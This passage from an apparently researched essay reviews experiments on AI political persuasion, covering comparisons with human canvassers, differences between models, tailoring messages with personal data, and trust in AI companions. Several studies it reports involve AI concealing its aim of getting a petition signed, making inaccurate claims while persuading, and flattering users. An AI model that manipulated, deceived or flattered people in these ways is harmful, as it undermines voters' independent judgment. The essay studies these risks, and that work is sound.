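Americans may have been harder to move because they had already heard so much about the candidates. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* suggests this explanation, citing the longer campaign and heavier news coverage in the United States. Kalla and Broockman explained the failure of canvassing late in a general election in much the same way.

Both canvassers and AI had more success with ballot measures. Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 participants without strong views, support was 22.7 points higher after a chat with an AI arguing for the proposal than after one with an AI arguing against it. AI and human canvassers both seem to have much more influence when people can't rely on a party label.

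The chats also affected people's plans to vote. Among Americans who were not already certain to vote, those who talked to an AI backing their own candidate rated their chance of voting 4 to 5 points higher than those who talked to the other side's AI. A demagogue could use such chats to get his supporters to the polls, although people who say they will vote don't always do so.

The results in Canada and Poland support the idea that AI persuades with information, since it lost more than half its effect when it had to avoid facts. But an AI that can't mention facts may also write vaguely or dodge questions, which would make it less persuasive for other reasons. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that most of the AIs' claims were accurate, but that the AIs promoting right-leaning candidates made more false claims in every country.

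### Differences between models

The choice of AI model also matters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 Americans. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for immigrants living in the country illegally. They measured the share of people who took the AI's side.

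In the first experiment, AI raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign-style video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page, so the team used an earlier study to estimate that the video would have raised support by 5.9 points. AI raised it by 13.6. The earlier study had found no clear difference between AI and video, which suggests that newer models are more persuasive.

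This experiment compared AI chats with videos, not with human conversations. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chat had seven turns and more than 600 words from the AI. As with the 200-word message, some of the AI's advantage may come from the extra time and material.

A second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models that were then new:

| Model | Average effect (points) | With no advice on how to persuade | With instructions to use information |
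|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 lost almost half its effect when given the same instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues had used for their AI. This is some evidence against the view that more information is always more persuasive. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten persuasion strategies. Opinions changed more when the AI suggested an action, such as calling a representative. Heavier use of named sources and numbers made no clear difference.

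These ratings don't directly contradict the claim counts, because an AI can make many checkable claims without naming a source or giving a number. People who are already being persuaded may also prompt the AI to suggest more actions, in which case the suggestions would result from persuasion rather than cause it. The safest reading is that information helps some models in some settings, and throughput explains AI's lead over debaters better than any particular way of using it.

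If a campaign's choice of model can change its effect by several points, the companies that make the most persuasive models gain power over politics. The models tested almost never refused to argue their assigned side, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could favor one campaign by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both campaigns have equal access.

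### Donations and signatures

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI's lead extended to raising real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to raise donations for the same charity. Claude had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. After the chat, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

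Compared with a non-political chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. AI persuaded somewhat more people to give than the canvassers did, but most of the difference came from larger gifts. People also found AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Any advantage that human warmth gives canvassers in person did not appear in typed chat.

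The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, measured action differently and had no human persuaders. In the first experiment, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points. The increase in the second was 19.7 points. The AI had instructions not to reveal that its goal was to get a signature. The team found that these effects matched or exceeded many of those from face-to-face canvassing in earlier petition experiments, though the earlier results varied widely.

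The choice of strategy mattered less for signatures than for opinions. Across the eight strategies, the effect on signing ranged from 16.2 points for supplying facts to 23.7 for an AI that could use any of the strategies, while the effect on opinion ranged from almost nothing to a clear shift. People's ratings of how much they had learned closely tracked changes in opinion, but not signatures.

In the second experiment, as in the first, the team found no clear link between changing opinions and winning signatures. But they compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link, and the results don't show that opinions and actions are unrelated. Still, AI's lead over debaters in changing opinions is weak evidence about which would draw more people to a street protest.

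The AI's influence was weaker when acting took effort. In the first petition experiment, participants could also raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking a screen up to 100 times, which takes far less effort than marching or knocking on doors. The conversation added an average of 2.3 clicks, but with one popular petition on child poverty excluded, the effect was not distinguishable from zero.

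### After the conversation

By Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points, with a probable range of 0.5 to 2.4.

About 69 percent of the people in the three opinion experiments answered the follow-up. Those who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a person, so dropout probably doesn't explain the lead. Unlike the main experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered, which leaves more room for chance findings.

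The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the team gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave this time. This may not matter to a charity, which has already received the first gift.

Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the effect on American voters' preferences remained more than a month later. They based this figure on how much of each person's initial change remained at the follow-up. A direct comparison of the two groups gave a similar share, 26 percent, but the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

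### What typed chats with paid strangers leave untested

Participants in these experiments were paid volunteers. In the main experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, many came back for several conversations. AI's lead held in participants' first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups, but every subgroup consisted of volunteers. People who avoid political conversations may be harder to persuade, or may close the window after the first 294-word message.

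Typed chat also puts human persuaders at an unusual disadvantage. A debater took 95 seconds to type 54 words, while someone speaking at 150 words a minute would say nearly 240 in that time. A talking AI would lose much of its speed advantage because people can only listen so fast. Human persuaders might therefore catch up in speech, unless they run out of facts or AI turns out to have other strengths.

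Speech also adds a voice and a face, which may help human persuaders more than AI, though research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. We can't infer from either result how AI would compare with a canvasser at the door.

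The human persuaders also had no history with the people they talked to. The team note that messages between friends can be unusually effective, so a neighbour or fellow choir member might do much better than a world champion debater. They add that experienced politicians might also do better than the people they tested. Many of a demagogue's followers have admired him for years before they meet him, and none of these experiments compared AI with someone like that.

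## Experiments on tailoring the message to the person

When researchers have given AI personal data about the people it was trying to persuade, it has usually become only slightly more persuasive. Many warnings about AI persuasion assume that tailoring would make it much more effective. An AI could use voter files, social media or old chats to learn some of what a friend or long-time follower already knows about a person, such as what they worry about and which arguments annoy them, and fit its argument to each listener.

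### Three ways to use personal data

The largest test is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. In total, 42,357 people took part 76,977 times. As in the later contests with debaters, the team measured opinion on a 0-to-100 scale and compared it with a control group's.

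In the first experiment, the team put the person's opening rating directly into the AI's instructions, along with a short explanation, in the person's own words, of why they held that view.

In the second, they fine-tuned some of the models, or trained them further, on persuasive conversations chosen from the first experiment. About half of these conversations came with information about the person, which included their opinion, their explanation of it and nine other details, such as age, education, party and trust in AI.

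The third method used a reward model, a second AI trained on past conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. At each turn, the main model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. In a random half of these conversations, the reward model also received the person's details.

Without tailoring, the conversations moved opinion by 8.5 percentage points. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, with a probable range of 0.22 to 0.64. No tailoring method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

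If an untailored conversation has an effect of 9 points, tailoring would raise it to 9.43, or about 5 percent. A campaign with 10 million conversations would gain about as much from tailoring all of them as from holding another 480,000 untailored ones. That could be worth paying for if it's expensive to get people to talk, but it wouldn't make a mediocre persuader powerful. Each extra factual claim was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points, so the gain from tailoring was roughly the same as that associated with one or two more claims.

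The experiments measured the value of having the data in advance. The conversations averaged seven turns, so even an AI that began with no information could respond to what people told it. The total benefit of adapting to a person may therefore be larger than 0.43 points.

### Larger gains from other changes

The same experiments tested several other ways to make AI more persuasive. The percentages show each gain relative to the effect without the change.

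| Change | Gain (points) | Gain (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring with personal data | 0.4 | 5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 | 41 to 52 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 27 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 | 32 |
| Reward model added to leading commercial models | 0.6 | 6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training (predicted) | 1.6 | 15 |

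For commercial models, adding a reward model helped barely more than tailoring did, but the companies' own training made a large difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

The reward model raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. A model that size can run on a laptop, so a demagogue might not need the cooperation of a large AI company.

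Two of the eight persuasion strategies also adapted to the listener. Moral reframing ties an argument to values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, as used in these experiments, drew out the listener's views before arguing. Both worked less well than telling the AI to be as persuasive as possible. Using facts worked best, which is consistent with the later finding that slowing an AI down and shortening its messages removes its lead over human debaters.

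The most persuasive methods tended to make the AI less accurate. Across all the experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81 percent of the AI's claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, accuracy was 62 percent when its instructions emphasised facts and 78 percent when they didn't. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling a model to make up information lowered its accuracy further but didn't make it more persuasive.

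The team then estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining the best model, training, instructions and tailoring. Such an AI would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who started out opposed. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

A month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. That figure covers its conversations as a whole, so we can't tell whether tailoring makes an effect last longer. This is a guess, but a tailored argument might be easier to remember because it concerns the person's own life.

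### The 81 percent figure

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans each debated either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

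With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of participants agreeing more with its side by 81.2 percent, compared with human opponents who didn't have it. The two groups differed in both the type of opponent and the information available to it, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring.

An 81.2 percent increase in odds also doesn't mean that 81.2 percent more people changed their minds. Suppose someone has an even chance of ending up above a certain level of agreement after debating a human. Their odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying the odds by 1.812 gives a chance of

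$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 64.4\%$$

The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. Compared with the human opponents, GPT-4's odds were 81.2 percent higher with the data and 21.9 percent higher without it, though the second difference could easily be chance. The data therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 percent (1.812 / 1.219).

The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error. The probable range runs from a 2.9 percent fall in the odds to a 127.6 percent rise, so the experiment can't rule out either that the data made no difference or that it gave a large benefit. Each combination of opponent and data had only 150 debates.

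Human opponents did no better with the data than without it. They had only a few minutes to read it, think of a suitable argument and type it out, and an AI should have an advantage under that time limit.

Tailoring might matter more in these debates than in the *Science* experiments because the team told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. An AI with room for only two arguments benefits from knowing which ones suit the listener, whereas an AI with room for twenty will probably include a suitable one anyway. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data affected which issues GPT-4 raised, because its writing style was much the same with and without the data.

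### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

Some early studies found a clearer benefit, partly because they made an easier comparison. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports studies with 1,788 participants in total. In the first, an OpenAI model wrote one iPhone advertisement for outgoing people and another for reserved people, and 120 participants rated which was more effective. The more outgoing a participant was, the more they favoured the advertisement for outgoing people. The same pattern held for openness to experience and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

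A repeat with 471 people gave similar results. Telling participants that AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no detectable difference.

So even a simple prompt can produce advertising that appeals more to one personality than another. But people can rate an advertisement as effective without changing their minds because of it. The test also compared matched advertisements with ones written for the opposite personality, whereas a campaign deciding whether to pay for personal data needs to know how a matched message compares with its best generic one.

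Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personality. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, reported later experiments in which pop-up warnings about targeting did not remove this advantage.

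Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared matched, mismatched and generic messages in one experiment with 8,587 Americans, and measured opinions rather than ratings of the messages. GPT-4 wrote arguments of about 200 words on four issues. Some participants read an argument tailored to between one and nine of their own characteristics, such as age, religion and party. Others read one tailored to characteristics they didn't have, or one that wasn't tailored at all. The table shows the effect on opinion, in percentage points, relative to people who read nothing.

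| Issue | Correct details | Wrong details | No details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average across the issues, the effects of tailored and generic arguments were too close to tell apart. On NATO, the correctly tailored argument did 4.7 points better than the mismatched one but 2.8 points worse than the generic one. Tailoring to nine characteristics worked no better than tailoring to one.

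GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe. It may also have treated everyone in a group as typical of it, so that a Democrat who disagreed with the party on China got an argument written for a typical Democrat. Participants were slightly more likely to think that AI had written the message when it was tailored to them.

The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that demographic facts are too crude, and that tailoring to personality and values would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result did not rule this out. But they pointed out that campaigns can get data on age and party, and usually not psychological profiles.

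The *Science* experiments help with this dispute because the AI could read people's own explanations of their views. These explanations are more relevant to a political argument than age or personality test scores, but the gain from tailoring was still under a point. The explanations were short, though, and the team didn't test personality separately.

Campaigns can also tailor messages using survey results instead of a model's guesses about what people like. In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues used surveys to measure how people responded to a set of existing messages, then chose messages for new participants by age, gender and party. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports in a summary that the study had over 5,000 participants and that the chosen messages did better than giving everyone the single best one, for example on immigration. The advantage varied a lot between policies and was smaller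 in a second experiment. Again, extra data didn't help. David Rand, a member of the team, told MIT News that targeting by one attribute worked as well as targeting by several.

This approach may have worked better than GPT-4's because it relied on measured reactions. But the personalised reward model in the *Science* experiments also learned from people's reactions and produced only a small gain, so better prediction alone may not be enough.

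### Why one argument often suits everyone

Tailoring helps only if different people need different arguments. Suppose a campaign has one argument about cost and another about fairness, and the public divides equally into two groups:

| Argument | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 9 points | 7 points | 8 points |
| Fairness | 7 points | 8 points | 7.5 points |

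The cost argument is the best single message, moving opinion by 8 points on average. Giving each group the argument that moves it more raises the average to 8.5 points, so perfect tailoring adds half a point.

Now suppose the fairness argument moves group 2 by only 6 points. The groups still respond differently, but the cost argument is best for both and tailoring gains nothing. In general, if $p_g$ is the share of people in group $g$ and $e_{gm}$ is the effect of message $m$ on that group, the most that tailoring can gain is

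$$\sum_g p_g \max_m e_{gm} \; - \; \max_m \sum_g p_g e_{gm}$$

The first term is the average effect when everyone gets the best message for their group. The second term is the average effect when everyone gets the best single message. The two terms are equal when one message is best for every group.

Putting people in the wrong group reduces the gain further. In the example in the table, a person who gets the wrong argument moves by only 7 points. If the campaign puts people in the right group two-thirds of the time, the average falls to 8, the same as for the generic message. With more mistakes than that, tailoring does worse than the generic message. This could explain why GPT-4's tailored arguments did worse than its generic ones on China and NATO.

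Evidence from ordinary political advertising suggests that people respond alike. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. According to the corrected figures in *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, an advertisement changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points on average. The effects on Democrats and Republicans differed by about 1.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0, so there may have been no difference. Advertisements that attacked one candidate had similar effects to those that promoted the other.

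The evidence for uniform responses isn't perfect. The team ran four statistical tests of whether the effects varied more than chance would produce. Three found no clear variation, but the fourth, on how subgroups rated the candidates, found some. One of the three came closer to finding variation than the original article indicated, because the article misprinted the p-value of 0.0961 as 0.96.

Averages can also hide strong reactions in small groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) makes this criticism of research on social media, and cites a large field experiment in which a campaign had no effect on average but affected turnout in particular groups. The canvassing group Working America also won more votes by testing which voters responded and concentrating on them. But this is a way to choose whom to talk to, and a campaign could get the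 whole benefit while giving all of those voters the same message.

People's responses may differ more when a message is about identity, as the opposite reactions to the Nazi marches in Hamburg suggest. The AI experiments mostly used policy arguments, which rarely push people in opposite directions. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much tailoring could help a demagogue whose appeal rests on hostility to some group.

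### Advertisements and heartbeats

Later work on AI advertising mostly compares AI with human writers. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues asked 400 people to choose between AI-written and human-written advertisements tailored to their personality type. Participants chose the AI-written ones 51.1 percent of the time, effectively a tie. The result shows that AI can tailor advertisements as well as a person can, but because the study included no untailored versions, it doesn't show whether tailoring makes them more effective.

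A second study, with 800 people, replaced personality-based appeals with ones that work on most people, such as expert authority or popularity. This time participants preferred the AI's advertisements 59.1 percent of the time. Because the two studies used different materials, they don't prove that AI is better at general appeals than at personal ones. But the results are consistent with the political experiments, where much of AI's persuasiveness came from its generic messages.

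In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. GPT-4's texts drew on each reader's profile but changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. Training a small open model on persuasive arguments made its texts more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. All the AI texts were personalised, so the experiment can't show what tailoring added, but it does show that having a profile of the reader doesn't guarantee any effect.

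An AI could also adapt to reactions that people don't put into words. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people talked to a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot through a virtual reality headset with sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each person held four conversations in which the chatbot argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received the sensor readings and had instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone.

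Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot with sensing 1.42 points more persuasive than the one without, on a seven-point scale. Across all the conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with sensing than without, also on a seven-point scale. They moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

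This effect is much larger than that of tailoring in the *Science* experiments, but 24 people are too few for a precise estimate. The chatbot without sensor readings also had no instructions to infer the person's state, so the comparison changed two things at once. In a preliminary test, judges rarely saw any emotional adaptation when the chatbot had the instructions but no readings. Even so, the readings may have worked only by changing the chatbot's style. With sensing on, it asked fewer questions and made more statements, which people may have found more convincing regardless of their heart activity.

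Researchers could check this by giving the chatbot another person's readings. If it remained just as persuasive, the benefit would not come from reading the listener's body.

After the team told participants about the sensing, the sensing chatbot's lead in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, which could be chance. But the disclosure always came halfway through the session, when people may also have been getting tired of arguing.

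### Private histories and changing promises

These experiments used much less personal data than a chatbot company may hold. Over several months, a regular user may have told a chatbot about debts, illnesses, family quarrels and fears. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny says that people often write to chatbots as they would to a confidant, and that a chatbot could prompt them to reveal more. He adds that most research has matched messages to a single personality trait, while AI could combine many. But he thinks too much personalisation could backfire if people find it creepy.

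More data about a person may not make tailored messages much more persuasive. GPT-4's messages did no better when tailored to nine characteristics than to one, and Tappin and colleagues also found no benefit from using several instead of one. But those characteristics were facts such as age and party, which are weak evidence of how someone reasons. A long history could show that a person ignores statistics but often changes their mind after hearing about a neighbour's experience. None of these experiments let an AI learn from the same person's reactions to earlier attempts at persuasion, and the reward model learned only from other people's reactions.

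Even a perfect record of past reactions can only help an AI match existing arguments to people, so the gain is limited by how much people's reactions to those arguments differ. In the example with two arguments, an AI that always chose the right one would still gain only half a point. A long history would be much more valuable if it revealed personal arguments that no generic message could contain, such as how a policy would affect the user's sick father.

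To test whether knowing a person makes an AI more persuasive, researchers could recruit people willing to share their chat histories and randomly give an AI the person's own history, someone else's or none. Comparing the first two groups would show whether accurate information matters, and comparing the first and last would show whether a tailored conversation persuades more than a good generic one. The AI would have to keep its messages the same length in all three groups, so that the effect of listing more facts isn't mistaken for the effect of knowing the person. Any effect of trust built up over months of chatting would need a separate test.

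In most of the political experiments, the AI could tailor its argument but not its conclusion. A politician can also vary the promise, as the Nazis did in leaflets for different occupational groups. Teeny imagines an AI that searches hundreds of a politician's real statements and shows each voter only the one closest to their values. People differ far more in what they want from a government than in which argument for a given policy persuades them, so this kind of tailoring could have a much larger effect. An experiment could test this by comparing an AI that chooses which of a candidate's many policies to mention to each voter with one that tells everyone about the candidate's most popular policy.

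## Studies of repeated contact, trust and AI companionship

A chatbot that someone has talked to for months may have their affection and trust as well as their personal data. Barnes's companion bot relies on this. The strongest version of the claim that AI could outdo any demagogue also relies on it, holding that people who dismiss a stranger's arguments might gradually adopt a friend's views.

Researchers who follow chatbot users for weeks mostly measure attachment and dependence. Someone who is attached to a chatbot feels close to it and would be sad to lose it. Someone who depends on it feels a need for it, even if they enjoy it less than they used to. A person can be attached or dependent without changing any of their beliefs.

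### How many people have an AI companion

The polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital interviewed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. According to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026), 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it for company. Among those who used AI every day, half had used it for company.

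Other surveys give very different figures because they define companionship differently. In Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), four in five British people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, but only about half of them did so regularly. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counted 27 percent of American adults online as companion users, including people who used a chatbot only for amusement. Of these users, 31 percent considered their AI a friend, or about 8 percent of all American adults online.

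Trust in an AI's advice may matter more for politics than friendship with it does. Among the American companion users, 46 percent trusted AI's information and advice a lot or completely. Eleven percent had used it to explore who or what to vote for, which is equivalent to about 3 percent of adults online. Young British users were warier, and only one in four trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit".

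None of these surveys can show how much influence the companions have. Gallup found that young people who used AI for company were lonely more often, but couldn't tell whether loneliness led them to the chatbot or the chatbot made them lonelier. Political influence raises the same problem. If users turned out to share their chatbot's politics, they might have chosen it for that reason, or it might simply agree with whatever they say. (In the American survey, 35 percent of companion users thought their bot agreed with them too much at times.)

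In 14 of the 16 countries, the Gallup figures also come from online samples that weren't randomly selected, so they may not describe young people in general. In the typical country, 93 percent had a close friend they saw in person, so most of them would have a human friend as well as any AI companion.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

To learn how a relationship affects people, researchers have to assign it at random. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came close by varying how much a chatbot acted like a friend to its users. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Adding more of the vector made the chatbot warmer, and subtracting it made the chatbot colder and more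 formal. The warm versions made jokes, claimed to have had their own experiences, and expressed emotions and interest in the user.

For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and randomly decided whether the chatbot could use their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

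In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points higher for engagement than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the friendly versions and risen for the cold ones. People never found the friendly versions more helpful. Moderate friendliness was the most appealing, and the friendliest version put people off.

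Attachment changed differently over the month. People felt sadder when conversations with the friendly versions ended, by 6 points, and sadness rose over time. They also felt better understood by the friendly versions, by 10 points, but that feeling declined. At the end, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of doing so were twice as high for month-long participants as for people who had talked to it only once, although the team didn't randomly assign people between the one-conversation and month-long studies.

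About 23 percent of participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. About one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one. When the conversations were also personal, there was about one additional case for every 11 people. The friendly versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month.

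People noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this made no detectable difference to how engaging or likeable they found it. Personal data similarly had only a small benefit in the tailoring experiments. Friendliness may have substituted for memory, since when the chatbot had no access to their history, people thought the friendly versions knew them better.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

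*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and told them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

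Emotional dependence was low after the first week, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month more dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable, after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so some may have talked more because they became lonelier during the month. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

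For the same amount of use, people who talked to the expressive voice were less dependent than those who typed, though this difference shrank with heavy use. Personal conversations also tended to go with less dependence than open-ended ones. In the British trial, however, personal conversations increased people's reliance on the chatbot compared with conversations about policy. These results may not conflict, because the two trials used different measures and comparisons.

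Both trials involved little contact compared with a friendship. The average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, or about two and a half hours over the month. Barnes imagined people talking to a companion for as long as they liked over several months. A month of short daily sessions was enough to produce some attachment, but it is a weak test of that scenario.

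### Opinions after weeks of contact

Kirk and colleagues did find one belief that changed with repeated contact. After a month of talking to a friendly version of the AI, people were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious, with feelings and self-awareness, than people who had talked to a cold version. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief.

This is still very different from adopting a friend's politics. The friendly chatbots had talked for weeks as if they had emotions, which gave people apparent evidence about AI consciousness. The reported results don't cover opinions on the British policies that some participants discussed for the whole month. Those opinions would have been a much better test of Barnes's argument.

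In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with one AI model about one topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) in spring 2025. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their views and how strongly they still held their original position. Other researchers can use the released data to check whether people report as much change after the fourth conversation as after the first.

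The data can't show how much change the AI caused. Everyone talked to an AI, so there is no control group, and people may misjudge how much their own views have changed. The models' instructions were to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and keep the person on the subject, rather than to promote a fixed position.

Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, and they may have been the ones who enjoyed arguing with a chatbot. In the month-long British trial, 89 percent of participants finished, so a study can keep people talking. But a campaign's chatbot might lose most of its audience before building any relationship with them.

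Long contact might also influence people indirectly, by weakening their ability to judge for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real, with an AI's help. They did 21 percent better while the AI was helping. But when they judged new items alone, they did 15.3 percent worse in week four than at the start. If this happens to regular users of AI assistants, they would find it harder to notice when an assistant had become slanted. The study was small, however, and had no group that practised without AI, so boredom could also explain the decline.

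### Liking an AI and trusting it

An AI companion could persuade its user in at least two ways. The user might like it and so want to please it or agree with it. Or they might trust it, meaning they think it is competent and honest, and so accept what it tells them without checking. A user might need ten supporting facts to accept an argument from a stranger but only one from a source they trust.

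There is some evidence against the first way. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had British adults talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group who recorded their views without talking to an AI. The AI flattered nearly everyone and softened its disagreements. This affected how people felt about the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. However, almost every conversation contained flattery, so there were few without it for comparison.

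The AI also changed people's opinions when it was not told to persuade them. When the team told it only to maintain a position, people moved towards that position. When it had no assigned position, people became more favourable to feminism. The owner of an AI companion might therefore be able to influence its users just by giving the companion opinions.

The evidence that trust matters is stronger but mostly correlational. Yazan (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 people a fictional decision in which an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded by it and relied on it more. But making the assistant warmer, or having it refer to the person's situation, didn't increase persuasion through trust. People may also rate an assistant as trustworthy because it has just convinced them.

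Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by controlling the AI's track record. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 hard questions, mostly on physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much influence the AI still had.

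When people learned the right answer after each discussion, they followed a consistently helpful AI 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, they couldn't tell the two apart by talking to them, and followed the helpful one 38 percent of the time and the wrong one 48 percent.

People mostly trusted the helpful AI from the start. Their trust didn't keep growing over time, and it fell only when they saw the AI make mistakes. This suggests that Barnes's assistant bot may not need months of good service to become influential, and that it mainly needs to avoid errors its users can see.

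In the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human ones 65 percent, and a good record helped the AI more than it helped the humans. But five discussions in one sitting involve much less contact than a relationship does, and few people have strong feelings about physics questions. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. This seems to conflict with the results on feminism, and may mean that flattery helps more when people have no settled opinion.

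### Warnings of political bias

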